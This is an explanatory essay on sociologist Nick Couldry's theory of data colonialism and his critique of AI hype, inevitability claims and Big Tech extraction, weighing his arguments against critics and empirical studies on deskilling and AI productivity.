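# Nick Couldry on AI hype, Big Tech power and AI safety

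## Couldry's work and the theory of data colonialism

Nick Couldry is a British sociologist of media and culture and an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). He writes about the power of large technology companies and, in recent years, about artificial intelligence. He worked as a lawyer and a musician before becoming an academic, according to The British Academy's *Professor Nick Couldry FBA*, and later headed the media departments at LSE and Goldsmiths. With Ulises Mejias, a Mexican-American media scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, he developed the theory of data colonialism, on which much of what he now says about AI is based.

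Couldry regards "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term. In *Interview with Nick Couldry*, he told the Brazilian legal scholars Alves and Morato that the products sold under that name make probabilistic predictions from patterns in vast datasets, and he accepts that such predictions can usefully support human knowledge. He objects to the companies, which in his view chose to build and spread AI in its present form, and he thinks societies could refuse it. He also thinks that the way a few firms take data and human thinking deserves the attention now given to imagined futures.

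The debate Couldry has joined uses several specialist terms. Generative AI systems are trained on very large collections of human-made material and produce text, images, code or sound on request. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

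### From media power to data

Couldry first studied television and the press. In LSE's *Spotlight On... Nick Couldry* he recalls wondering why people believe in media institutions, when the power to tell the stories of what happens in the world is "rather arbitrarily concentrated there". *The Place of Media Power* (2000) and *Media Rituals* (2002) came out of that question, and *Why Voice Matters* (2010) extended it to politics. LSE's list of his publications shows his subject shifting in the 2010s. He wrote with Joseph Turow about advertising and big data in 2014, and by 2018 the two had published "Media as data extraction". His concern about concentrated power stayed much the same, but its focus moved from broadcasters to platforms.

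Couldry and Mejias began working together in January 2016. They published their first article on data colonialism in 2018, then an academic book, *The Costs of Connection* (2019), and one for a wider audience, *Data Grab* (2024), whose last third is about resistance. In 2020 they founded the network Tierra Común ("common earth") with the Mexican feminist scholar Paola Ricaurte. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, the network's website supports dialogue with and among Latin American scholars and activists. On his own, Couldry has begun a trilogy with *The Space of the World* (2024), on social media, and *Predatory AI*, which Polity scheduled for November 2026.

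Before Couldry and Mejias wrote about "data colonialism", the geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues had used the phrase as a metaphor in 2016. In LSE's *Are we giving away too much online?* (2024), Couldry claims that he and Mejias were the first to mean it literally, as a new stage in colonialism's evolution.

### The thesis

The theory begins with datafication, the turning of everyday life into data that business or government can store, sort and use. A watch that logs a run and a warehouse scanner that times a worker's movements both do this. Data colonialism is the claim that the mass taking of such data amounts to a new stage of colonialism. Mejias (2019), in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, defines data colonialism as an emerging order that appropriates human life so that firms can continuously extract data from it for profit. The comparison rests on colonialism's dispossession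 of people, and Mejias does not claim that data collection looks like colonial conquest.

The historical argument starts around 1500, when Spain and Portugal, and later other European powers, seized land, minerals and the labour of conquered and enslaved people. Couldry and Mejias argue that capitalism could not have grown as it did without that seizure. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2021) draws on the historian Sven Beckert, whose work on cotton puts slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's history. Beckert finds that all-encompassing control over workers had its first great success on the plantations of the American South. He provides evidence that seizure and forced labour continued under industrial capitalism, whereas Marx had treated much of this as "primitive accumulation", an early stage that industrial capitalism left behind.

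In their account, the resource is now human life itself, which firms take in the form of data. Couldry and Mejias expect this seizure to prepare the ground for a new kind of capitalism, as the earlier one did, but they decline to describe the result. In *Colonized by Data*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) told an audience at Harvard that capitalism took two centuries to emerge from conquest, so nobody should assume they know where data extraction will end up. The caution is fair, but it means that the boldest part of the theory is a forecast nobody can check for a long time, unlike the claims about cotton and slavery, which rest on archives.

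Two further concepts, abstraction and data relations, explain how companies take data day to day. Marx's theory ties capitalism to labour relations, in which people sell their working time. Someone looking at friends' photographs is not working, yet a company profits from the record. Couldry and Mejias therefore draw on the Marxist theorist Moishe Postone's account of abstraction, which underlies labour relations. Before anyone can buy labour on a market, work has to be divided into priced units of a given length and kind. Couldry and Mejias argue that datafication does the same to the rest of life. They use the term "data relations" for social relations arranged so that firms can extract data from people, at work or outside it. They observe that labour relations and data relations fuse on an Amazon warehouse floor. In a 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton, they qualified this account, saying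 that firms often gain more by keeping data than by selling it, and that some of its value appears only in the firms' share prices.

A data territory is a space, typically a platform, that its owner designs to extract data continuously from what people do there. Couldry and Mejias give the example of an educational platform that records a child's every response and mistake. Social media are the most familiar data territories, but the pair insist that they are a small part of this extraction. They call the whole industry the "social quantification sector", which includes Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba along with device makers and data brokers.

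Couldry and Mejias draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano to explain how companies justify taking people's data. Quijano used "coloniality" for the ways of thinking that outlive the colonies, above all Europe's belief that its view of the world was the universal, rational one. Colonisers declared land *terra nullius*, nobody's land, free for those with the means to exploit it. Couldry and Mejias see the same assumption in the business cliché that data is the new oil, and in the "civilising narratives" that present extraction as a gift to the people whose data is taken.

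### The difference from surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, also published in 2019, covers much of the same subject, and Couldry and Mejias acknowledge a debt to it. Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to describe a business model in which companies such as Google collect records of people's behaviour to predict and steer it. Couldry and Mejias read her as treating this as a recent and deviant form of American capitalism, which societies can rein in to return capitalism to a healthier path. They reject the idea that there is a healthier path to return to, because they trace this pattern of extraction back five centuries.

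They also differ from Zuboff in geographical and economic scope. As they read her, she is mainly concerned with the freedom of citizens in the United States and Europe. They describe a world with two centres of extraction, China and the West, in which the people harmed most are the populations that historical colonialism had already harmed. They look well beyond search engines and social media, to logistics, gig work and the monitoring of badly paid employees. At Harvard they cited an IBM annual report which stated that 80 per cent of important data was inside corporations.

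The disagreement matters for policy because, if the problem is a deviant business model, strict regulation or a fairer bargain might fix it. Mejias rejects one such bargain, in which companies would pay people for their data. He asks readers to imagine finding hidden cameras at home and being offered a fee to leave them running. He grants that someone short of money might accept, but thinks the payment would only make the dispossession normal.

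### Colonialism without violence?

One objection to the theory of data colonialism is that colonial conquest killed people on an enormous scale and clicking "accept" does not. Segura and Waisbord (2019), in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, call colonialism "unthinkable without violence" and say the new label "unnecessarily muddles the analysis", when "data extractivism" would do. They single out a favourite comparison of Couldry and Mejias, between the *Requerimiento* of 1513 and an old version of the terms for Google's Chrome browser. The *Requerimiento* was a Spanish declaration that demanded submission to Church and Crown and threatened war and enslavement. Conquistadors read it aloud outside villages, often at night, to people who knew no Spanish. The Chrome terms gave Google a perpetual and irrevocable licence over whatever users posted. Both documents relied on a formal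 consent that nobody could meaningfully give, but Segura and Waisbord reply that only the *Requerimiento* was backed by an army.

At Harvard, Couldry first answered that the beginning of the new colonialism should be compared with the beginning of the old. This does little to help him, because he had said in the same talk that the early colonisers had only violence and deception to work with, since they had no prior social relations with the people they robbed. But that remark points to a better answer. Two centuries of capitalism have trained people to accept contracts, terms and conditions, and the thought that they won't have a job otherwise, so companies can now take what they want without soldiers. He adds that force has not vanished. When workers in Africa or Latin America spend their days viewing violent and obscene images for very low pay, to train AI or clean up platforms, he calls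 that violence on their bodies.

This dispute is partly about definition. If colonialism must involve physical force, Segura and Waisbord are right. If its essence is dispossession, Couldry and Mejias still have to show what people lose. That is harder than it seems, because logging someone's walk on their phone doesn't deprive them of the walk the way seizing a village's land deprives the village of its land.

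Their answer draws on Hegel and the Argentine-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel, from whom they take the idea that freedom needs a space where a person can be with their own thoughts, with no outside system in between. They argue that continuous tracking erodes that space and, with it, the "minimal integrity of the self". If they are right, the loss is serious. But at Harvard they cited marketing documents, which are good evidence of what firms would like to do but rather weak evidence of what has happened to anyone's sense of self.

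Segura and Waisbord's second objection was more empirical. Only 54.4 per cent of people in Latin America used the internet in 2015, and they took this as evidence that digital capitalism is selective and leaves out many of the poor. Couldry and Mejias replied that China had datafied intensely in less than half a century, and that American companies were already building connections in poorer countries through schemes such as Facebook's Free Basics, which offers limited free internet access. Their reply is reasonable as an account of where things are heading, but it doesn't rebut the narrower point that a theory built on heavily connected societies may fit others badly.

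Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, similarly argues that the theory treats "colonialism" and "the self" as fixed essences and neglects the particular histories behind them, especially China's. Couldry and Mejias reply that a general theory can identify a worldwide push to datafy without assuming that it plays out the same way everywhere. *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) instead uses the region's own social thought, including dependency theory, to develop a more nuanced account. It also draws on Dussel, as Couldry and Mejias do, so the two camps are closer than the titles suggest.

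### Would "capitalism" be enough?

The historian Quinn Slobodian writes in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that using words like "empire" for the power of American companies does no harm and may help to mobilise people, but adds little to the analysis. Decades ago, poorer countries already had to worry that a policy American companies disliked would drive out investment or lead to armed intervention.

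Couldry and Mejias had set out their answer in 2021. They argued that framing data extraction only in terms of capitalism ignores how capitalism came about and misses the sense of entitlement that Quijano described. They see that entitlement in AI companies that treat everything humanity has produced as material for their models. Their historical claim is well supported, but it proves less than they want, since someone can accept Beckert's account of cotton in full and still hold that companies collect data today because it is profitable.

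The colonial frame is more convincing about who is harmed. Couldry and Mejias point to workers in the Philippines who, for very low wages, remove violent videos that users elsewhere never see. Yet this evidence fits a more modest theory just as well. The scholar Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism", for example, holds that American technology firms profit from inequalities that earlier empires left behind in the Global South, which requires no new stage of colonialism. Couldry and Mejias describe their own causal claim as the most ambitious in the field, and examples of inherited inequality cannot support what it adds to Kwet's.

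### Stretching the word

Other critics fear that the comparison trivializes the history. At the Harvard talk, Sasha Costanza-Chock, then at MIT, objected to any suggestion that colonialism was over, and named Puerto Rico, Palestine and the Standing Rock pipeline dispute. Couldry and Mejias have since been more careful, telling D'Alton that the new colonialism adds a toolkit to the old, which "very much still continues in its effects". Even this wording doesn't quite meet the objection, because Costanza-Chock's examples were of people losing land now.

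Slobodian objects that the theory oversimplifies empires. Colonial subjects could hardly miss their subordination, while most people need a third party to point out that a company is harvesting their data. Empires also ruled through local middlemen, called compradors, and involved exchange, however unequal. *Data Grab* mentions such middlemen, but Slobodian thinks it treats them as a passing feature of conquest rather than as the way colonial rule worked. He adds that people get pleasure from their phones, and that more than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions or funds. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles" rather than "natives", because they are both exploited and enriched.

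Couldry and Mejias grant part of this. "We personally may even benefit from the system," they told D'Alton, since they use gig workers and are not gig workers themselves. That concession covers the convenience, but the pensions are harder to reconcile with the theory because they make many of the people whose data is taken part-owners of the companies taking it. Slobodian finds it hard to name an empire that worked like that.

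## His case against AI hype and claims of inevitability

Critics of AI hype make at least three claims that readers often confuse: that AI products do not work, that they work but what they do is not intelligence, and that societies can choose whether AI keeps developing and spreading in its present form. Couldry agrees with the second and third claims, but he does not think that AI fails to work.

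Couldry told Alves and Morato that AI prediction is useful. In his slides for *AI: The Social Reconstruction of Reality*, a talk at an event held by Brazil's statistics agency, he says AI could offer vast computing power to make predictions "beyond human capacities", for clearly specified and socially useful purposes, under citizens' control. According to the publisher's description of his book *Predatory AI* (2026), the calculating power of Big Tech's products "cannot be doubted". Couldry also notes in the slides, citing Magesh and colleagues (2024), that general-purpose AI may go wrong up to 82 per cent of the time on legal questions, and specialist legal tools up to 34 per cent. Those figures are now old, and he used them to argue only that guesses are not good enough for some purposes, not that AI is useless.

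In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman accuses the left of "AI denial", of ignoring the most important shift of our lifetimes. The accusation doesn't fit Couldry well, because he also thinks the shift is enormous.

### "Neither intelligent nor artificial"

In a May 2024 lecture to the Brazilian Academy of Sciences (2024), listed in the programme as "AI as myth and colonial landgrab", Couldry said that artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor artificial. When Alves and Morato later asked him to explain, he began by saying that he was not the first to make the point. Silva and Paniago (2025), in *A inteligência artificial não é inteligente nem artificial*, credit the same phrase to the Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis.

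Couldry starts from how language models work. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it and repeats. He calls this account of AI as prediction "common ground across data scientists". He cites Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru's "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which likened language models to parrots that string words together without understanding them, and more recent work by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton. Data scientists broadly agree on how language models produce their output, but they disagree about what follows from it. To conclude that AI is not intelligent, Couldry needs a further premise, that prediction cannot amount to intelligence however accurate it is. He comes closest to supplying one in his slides, where he writes that AI has no sense of what is true or false about the world beyond what people give it in training.

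"Not artificial" refers to the hidden human labour of labelling and checking the data that goes into AI systems, which Antonio Casilli, Milagros Miceli, Karen Hao and others have documented. The evidence for this labour is strong, but the wording is odd, since a bridge is artificial because people built it. The phrase makes sense only as a reply to someone who imagines that AI runs without people.

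Couldry argues that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term and says that John McCarthy, who coined it, "in effect admitted" as much decades ago. This is about half right. McCarthy, an American computer scientist, coined the term in 1955 for a proposal to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In a televised debate with the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, he recalled inventing it while trying to raise money. But he also said that he and Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers under the more modest title *Automata Studies*, and most of what they received was about automata, so he decided to be open about the goal of human-level intelligence. McCarthy was naming an ambition, and the fact that companies now put the name on products supports Couldry better than McCarthy's remark does.

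Couldry's slides also quote the technologist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, who argued in *Wired* in 2020 that "AI" is an ideology rather than a technology. They said the label helps a few technologists and investors to "claim all rewards from a widely distributed effort". This argument about credit and money would hold however capable AI systems were.

Couldry told Alves and Morato that if nobody contests the name, societies will start to redefine intelligence and knowledge in a way that discounts what people can do and gives "excessive value" to prediction on a vast scale. He expects the new definitions to suit the companies that own the infrastructure. At a conference in Bremen in October 2025, he applied the point to institutions. Axel Bruns (2025) reports in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* that Couldry argued that changing what counts as expertise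 changes who has authority inside an institution, how it defines its tasks and why anyone should regard it as legitimate. If a hospital began judging its doctors against a model's output, for instance, their standing would change even if their skills stayed the same.

### A test from mathematics

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs settled a question that had been open since the late 1970s. VP is, roughly, the class of algebraic expressions that a reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP includes VP along with expressions that look much harder to compute.

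The standard example uses the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square matrix (a table of numbers with as many rows as columns). If the rows of a two-by-two matrix are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n*-by-*n* matrix, each quantity is a sum of *n*! products (*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and each product takes one entry from every row and every column. The only difference is that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign.

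Those signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. Subtracting multiples of one row from another gives the answer in roughly *n*³ steps, or about 27,000 for a 30-by-30 matrix. The standard method for the permanent takes more than 2ⁿ steps, which is over a billion for the same matrix. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

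This is a hard test for the view that a predictor can only rearrange what people have already written. The proof has to rule out every possible short method, including those nobody has thought of, and there was no earlier proof to copy. Both proofs also have versions in Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so people don't have to accept them on the strength of fluent prose.

Couldry is still right that the technology works by prediction, even when a model writes a proof one fragment at a time. But this no longer supports his conclusion, because we can infer very little about how good a model's answers can be from the fact that it produces them by prediction. His slides describe ChatGPT as making "adequate guesses that we help refine". In mathematics, a model can now make guesses that add up to a discovery, and a program can reject the bad ones.

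He could appeal to the qualification in his slides, "except to the extent that humans train them". People did pose the question, build Lean and write the mathematics from which the models learned. But this defence would turn a claim about what AI can do into a claim about who deserves the credit. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, and nobody thinks this makes them unintelligent.

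"Only prediction" may still rule out human-like understanding. The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that systems such as ChatGPT communicate without understanding content, and that people turn their outputs into information of their own. A correct proof does not refute this, since it is not evidence that the machine experienced or grasped anything as a person would. But anyone who takes this view has to explain what understanding adds, given that its supposed absence did not prevent the proof. If "intelligence" means the ability to solve hard new problems, Couldry's denial is now wrong for at least part of mathematics. If it means having a human sense of the world, he may be right, though companies can sell their products without claiming that.

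Guesswork also works unusually well in mathematics, because software such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct. No equivalent can confirm that a legal strategy is wise or that a welfare decision is fair, so the proof does not show that AI is reliable in those areas. But human guesses there are hard to check for the same reason.

According to Bruns, Couldry granted in Bremen that language models are useful in some contexts, and that arguing otherwise can look like "remainder humanism", a backward-looking attempt to hold on to old ideas of what is distinctively human. His complaint that societies give prediction "excessive value" is still open to challenge, because how much value is excessive depends on what prediction can do. That objection does not apply to his concern about who controls knowledge. Two companies produced these proofs with models they own, and the more such models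 discover, the more it matters who decides what they work on.

### Civilising narratives and the gifts that come with them

In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry (2024) use the term "civilising narratives" for flattering stories about a technology that help the people who profit from it, even when the stories are true. They argue that colonial powers always needed a "civilising mission", a worldview that dismissed the alternatives and made the contributions of colonised people invisible. Christianity and Western science once filled that role. The book names three modern versions in its chapter headings. "Everyone Wants an Easier Life" presents data extraction as convenience, "This Is How We Connect!" presents it as community, and "AI Is Smarter than Humans" covers the narrative about AI.

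Mejias and Couldry's most useful comparison is with the electricity grid that the British brought to the Madras Presidency, in southern India, in the early twentieth century. At first the grid served only white residents. Later it powered trams, cinemas and hospitals for everyone else, as a kind of advertisement for colonial rule. It also powered weapons factories, prison fences and the lighthouses that guided ships carrying colonial goods. The two writers do not deny that the trams and hospital lights were real benefits, but they object to using those benefits to justify the system that came with them.

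Mejias and Couldry refer to machines that "purportedly" solve problems better than humans, a word that looks dated after AI's mathematical results in 2026. But if the comparison with electricity under empire holds, the narrative "AI Is Smarter than Humans" could be true of some tasks and still be used to justify taking people's data. Electricity also outlasted the empire, so the technology could be separated from the terms on which it arrived. This supports Couldry's case, though he and Mejias do not spell this out in the book.

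The theory becomes harder to refute if both true and false promises count as cover for extraction. Ana García Arranz's 2025 review of *Data Grab* praises its chapter on these stories for showing how firms turn digital progress into a moral imperative, so that people who resist seem to stand outside history. Noticing this rhetorical effect doesn't show whether the resisters are right. Mejias and Couldry offer a better test when they say they oppose using data only for profit, "without social validation and public control", because researchers can find out whether the public has any control over a given system.

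### From media myths to the myth of AI

Couldry made a similar argument long before generative AI. In a November 2013 lecture, summarised in LSE's *A Necessary Disenchantment*, he described several "myths" that make one source of knowledge about society look more privileged than it is. The "myth of the mediated centre" is the belief that society has a centre of value and meaning and that large media institutions give access to it. This belief benefits those institutions, along with governments and advertisers who want to reach whole populations. The "myth of us" is the belief that people come together naturally on social media platforms, although these groups did not exist until the platforms began attracting users.

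*A Necessary Disenchantment* (2013), Culture Digitally's excerpt from the lecture, defines the more ambitious "myth of Big Data" as the belief that big data are "now our primary route to knowing the social". Couldry objected that data analysis combines fragments of people's recorded acts into patterns that have little to do with how those people understand their lives. He compared the result to Gogol's novel *Dead Souls*, in which a swindler collects dead serfs who still have financial value on paper.

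He also pointed out that advocates of big data were ambiguous about what it offered. They promised it would reveal society's hidden order, but when acting on the data looked morally awkward, they said it provided only probabilities. AI companies are open to a similar complaint when they advertise intelligence and then warn customers to check the answers.

Couldry uses "myth" to mean a belief that ordinary people can help produce, not a lie that elites tell everyone else. He said in 2013 that "we are all, potentially, involved in producing these myths through our everyday actions". For example, someone who switches on the evening news to find out what is happening in the country helps to make television central. This is the older work's most valuable contribution to his account of AI, because it explains how a belief can spread without a conspiracy and become truer as people act on it.

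### The case against inevitability

Couldry's examples of the inevitability claim come from companies that sell AI products. In his slides, he quotes Jared Spataro, a Microsoft executive, who said in 2023 that "everyone is going to have to learn how to use AI". He also quotes a 2024 advertisement for the legal research service Lexis+, which reads, "AI won't replace lawyers – lawyers who use AI will replace lawyers who don't". Strictly, both quotations warn individual workers to adapt, rather than claim that AI will spread whatever societies decide. But if enough workers take the advice, the effect is much the same.

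A lawyer might prefer that no firm used AI. But if she believes the advertisement, she expects her rivals to use AI, so she buys it too, which gives the next lawyer another reason to buy. The prediction comes true partly because people believed it. Couldry describes this pressure as force without violence, exerted through the norm of "this is how things are". In a talk in Bremen, he added that companies insert AI features into everyday software where users cannot avoid them, which he called a forced change. He also said in that talk that ordinary users willingly support the transformation and that it is not a revolution from above. These statements are in tension, but both can be true of the lawyer, who chooses freely among options that other people's choices have narrowed.

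Asher Kessler and Couldry argued in *The elite contradictions of generative AI* (2024), a reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people who accept AI as inevitable tend to stop asking what it is for. In a passage highlighted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they wrote that letting technological progress "colonize our future" makes it harder to ask "what are we doing (and why)?" In his slides, Couldry asks more specifically who benefits from a system, who might be harmed by it, who evaluates it, and who can switch it off if it fails or damages the way a society defines expertise. He also cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on the choice between AI that supplements human labour and AI that replaces it.

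There is some evidence that societies can make such choices. LSE reported in 2024 that 17 communities in the United States had banned police from using facial recognition software. *Data Grab* describes how Google delayed MusicLM, which generates music from written instructions, and then released a version that refused to copy specific artists. Mejias and Couldry think fear of lawsuits probably explains the delay. In both cases people changed how a technology was used, but nobody stopped its development. These examples are still enough to support most of Couldry's argument, which is about the terms on which societies accept AI.

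Competition is the hardest problem for Couldry. A firm or country that refuses AI alone may lose ground to those that use it, even where refusing together would work. He partly accepts this. He told Alves and Morato that practical resistance is "difficult to see clearly" at this stage and will need large-scale collaboration across national borders. He also makes gloomy forecasts of his own, saying in the 2024 LSE interview that the change under way in social life will "become enforced until there is no way out of it". He meant this as a warning and added that "it doesn't need to go this way", but a reader who remembered only the forecast would have as little reason to resist as one who believed the Lexis+ advertisement.

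## Extraction, corporate power and dependence on AI

In his Bremen keynote of October 2025, Couldry described twenty years in which companies took steadily more from people. They began by turning everyday life into data, which social media companies then used to hold people's attention and steer what they buy and how they act as citizens. Bruns's report of the talk describes AI as "the corporate capture of the human mind itself". That phrase covers several complaints that need different evidence. Companies train their models on people's published work, and they collect the questions and corrections that people type into AI products. People who rely on those products may also lose skills.

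### Published work as training data

Couldry gives the example of someone who writes a beautiful song and puts it online because they are proud of it. An AI company can copy the song and train a model on it without spying on the songwriter, so Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism doesn't cover the case. Couldry thinks the colonial theory explains it better because that theory is about taking, whether or not it involves surveillance.

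Couldry was blunter in June 2026, when he called taking the data a "deeply colonial act" in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*. He considers it colonial to reason that a company may take material, and is even entitled to take it, because it is "just out there".

One reply to Couldry is that musicians have always learned from other people's songs without paying to do so. Courts have partly accepted this argument. In June 2025 the US judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but he did not extend this to the library of pirated copies it had also built, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. So companies do not have the general entitlement that Couldry describes, though some acted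 for years as if they did.

In Bremen he went further and said that generative AI cannot exist without capturing copyrighted content, which is too strong a claim. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and used it to train two small models that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Nobody has shown that this would work for the largest systems, but it suggests that companies took other copyrighted text by choice.

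Where the victims live also complicates the comparison with colonialism. Axios notes that the text behind most language models comes largely from North America and Europe. If so, most of the people whose writing companies have taken live in rich countries, which is unusual for colonialism. The Indigenous critics in the same article complain partly of being left out. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, says that consulting Indigenous communities is slow and costly for firms racing against Chinese competitors. Brian Ritchie, a Cree founder of an AI company, says he has seen no history of Indigenous people being involved in the training. Excluding people and taking their work both harm them, but remedying one harm can make the other worse.

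In Bremen, Couldry also considered a friendlier description of AI, as a new cultural technology that represents our culture back to us. Henry Farrell and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which compares language models with prices, election results and gross domestic product, all of which condense what huge numbers of people know or want. They acknowledge that such summaries can do harm, citing the central banks that watched a few economic variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market. Couldry answered that AI works very differently from earlier cultural technologies. Ownership is probably the difference that matters most for his case, since a company owns ChatGPT but nobody owns the price system.

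### Questions, drafts and corrections

When people use an AI product, they ask questions, reject drafts, reword requests and change their minds about what they wanted. Couldry argued in Bremen that all this serves as training data, so extraction now reaches into how people think. He added that workers must keep correcting substandard output, so they improve the product while paying to use it. The chat window is an example of what *Data Grab* calls a data territory.

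How far this is true depends on the contract. Since 2023 OpenAI has let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training, and it excludes business customers' data unless they agree to share it. A large law firm with a business account therefore has its drafts excluded by default, while a student has to find the setting. The capture of data is not total, but this arrangement fits Couldry's older complaint that people consent without noticing.

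Changing a setting is less likely to resolve Couldry's worry about personalised AI. An assistant that books someone's travel and answers their email needs access to their calendar, messages and bank card. Bruns reports that Couldry expects such systems to take in all of a person's life data and share it with the provider. The user can't withhold the data and still get the service, at least when the assistant runs on the company's computers.

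### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Couldry calls the way a society makes its knowledge, ideas and plans "cognitive production". He thinks AI could improve it by giving people more information and possibilities to work with. He fears AI will instead make them dependent, which would be very good for profits. A child who can scan a homework assignment and get the start of an answer at once has little reason to do homework without AI again.

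The best-known test of this is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), for which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with notes and textbooks only, with a chatbot built on GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that used teachers' input to give hints and held back the answers. The plain chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

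Adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The assisted group was not significantly faster either. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

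Both experiments show people failing to acquire a skill over a period of hours, but Couldry also says that people will lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied that kind of loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. This is the closest evidence here to what Couldry fears, but it was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The software also recognises images rather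 than writing text.

Other evidence goes against Couldry, whose book *Predatory AI* has a chapter titled "AI at Work Isn't Working". For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI system that suggested replies. Agents with the system resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the less experienced ones gained most. When the system went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it.

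Together, the studies suggest that a tool's design and the way people use it matter a great deal. Both versions given to the Turkish pupils used the same underlying model, which counts against the view that AI deskills people by its nature. But Couldry's claim is usually about who designs the tools, and a company that earns money from use has a reason to offer the version pupils like. That incentive isn't decisive, since OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT in July 2025 that guides students with questions. But students can switch it off, and those who need it most are presumably the most likely to do so.

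In Bremen, Couldry raised a much larger possibility, the "deconscientisation" of society. The word comes from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who used "conscientisation" to mean learning to see and challenge the conditions that oppress you. We can't use a maths exam to find out whether a whole society is losing that ability, and it is hard to say what evidence would show it.

### The wrong social contract

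The thesis of Couldry's *Predatory AI* is that the present social contract with AI is wrong because it puts corporate profit first. He uses "social contract" to mean the terms, mostly unspoken, on which a society accepts AI products. Booksellers gave publication dates for the paperback ranging from 26 November 2026 to 19 January 2027. Polity's description and chapter list outline the argument but don't give its evidence. Couldry objects to "ever greater cognitive dependence on business products" and to neglect of the environmental harm, and he sees the damage in work, education and the creative sectors. He also promises to debunk the philosophical prejudices that he says stop people valuing their own minds.

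Couldry's argument is modelled on social media. According to the publisher's summary of *The Space of the World* (Couldry, 2024), "humanity has made a huge mistake" by handing technology companies the decisions that shaped where people now meet. The "space of the world" is Couldry's name for the environment that contains every space in which people could be social. He thinks societies went wrong in letting profit-seeking companies design it, track everyone in order to sell attention, and expand their platforms without limit. Size matters because people need small enough groups to talk to each other, which is why a party host invites twenty people, or perhaps a hundred, rather than seven billion.

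In a review of the book, Flew (2026) explains that Couldry holds platforms responsible for promoting and commercialising "affective polarization", hostility towards people in the other political camp. The experimental evidence is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarisation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered feeds on X to show fewer or more hostile political posts, and users' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a hundred-point scale. Flew says Couldry sees limits to studies of how individuals respond to particular content, an objection that would also apply to these experiments. The objection is reasonable, because changing one person's feed leaves the rest of society as it was, but it also makes Couldry's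 diagnosis hard to test.

Like social media companies, AI companies spread a product to enormous numbers of people before anyone knew its effects. The parallel is weaker on lock-in, because people stay on a social network to be where their friends are, but can switch chatbots on their own in an afternoon. AI companies could still lock in customers in other ways, such as through employers and schools, or through an assistant that has years of someone's personal history.

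In 2026 Couldry discussed an essay in which Amodei proposed "to break the link between the generation of economic value and self-worth". Goodman reports in *LSE Professor Nick Couldry on AI's Impending Social Crisis* that Couldry asked how far people are prepared to treat intelligence itself as a utility. The comparison could support his argument, since societies often regulate water companies' prices and test tap water.

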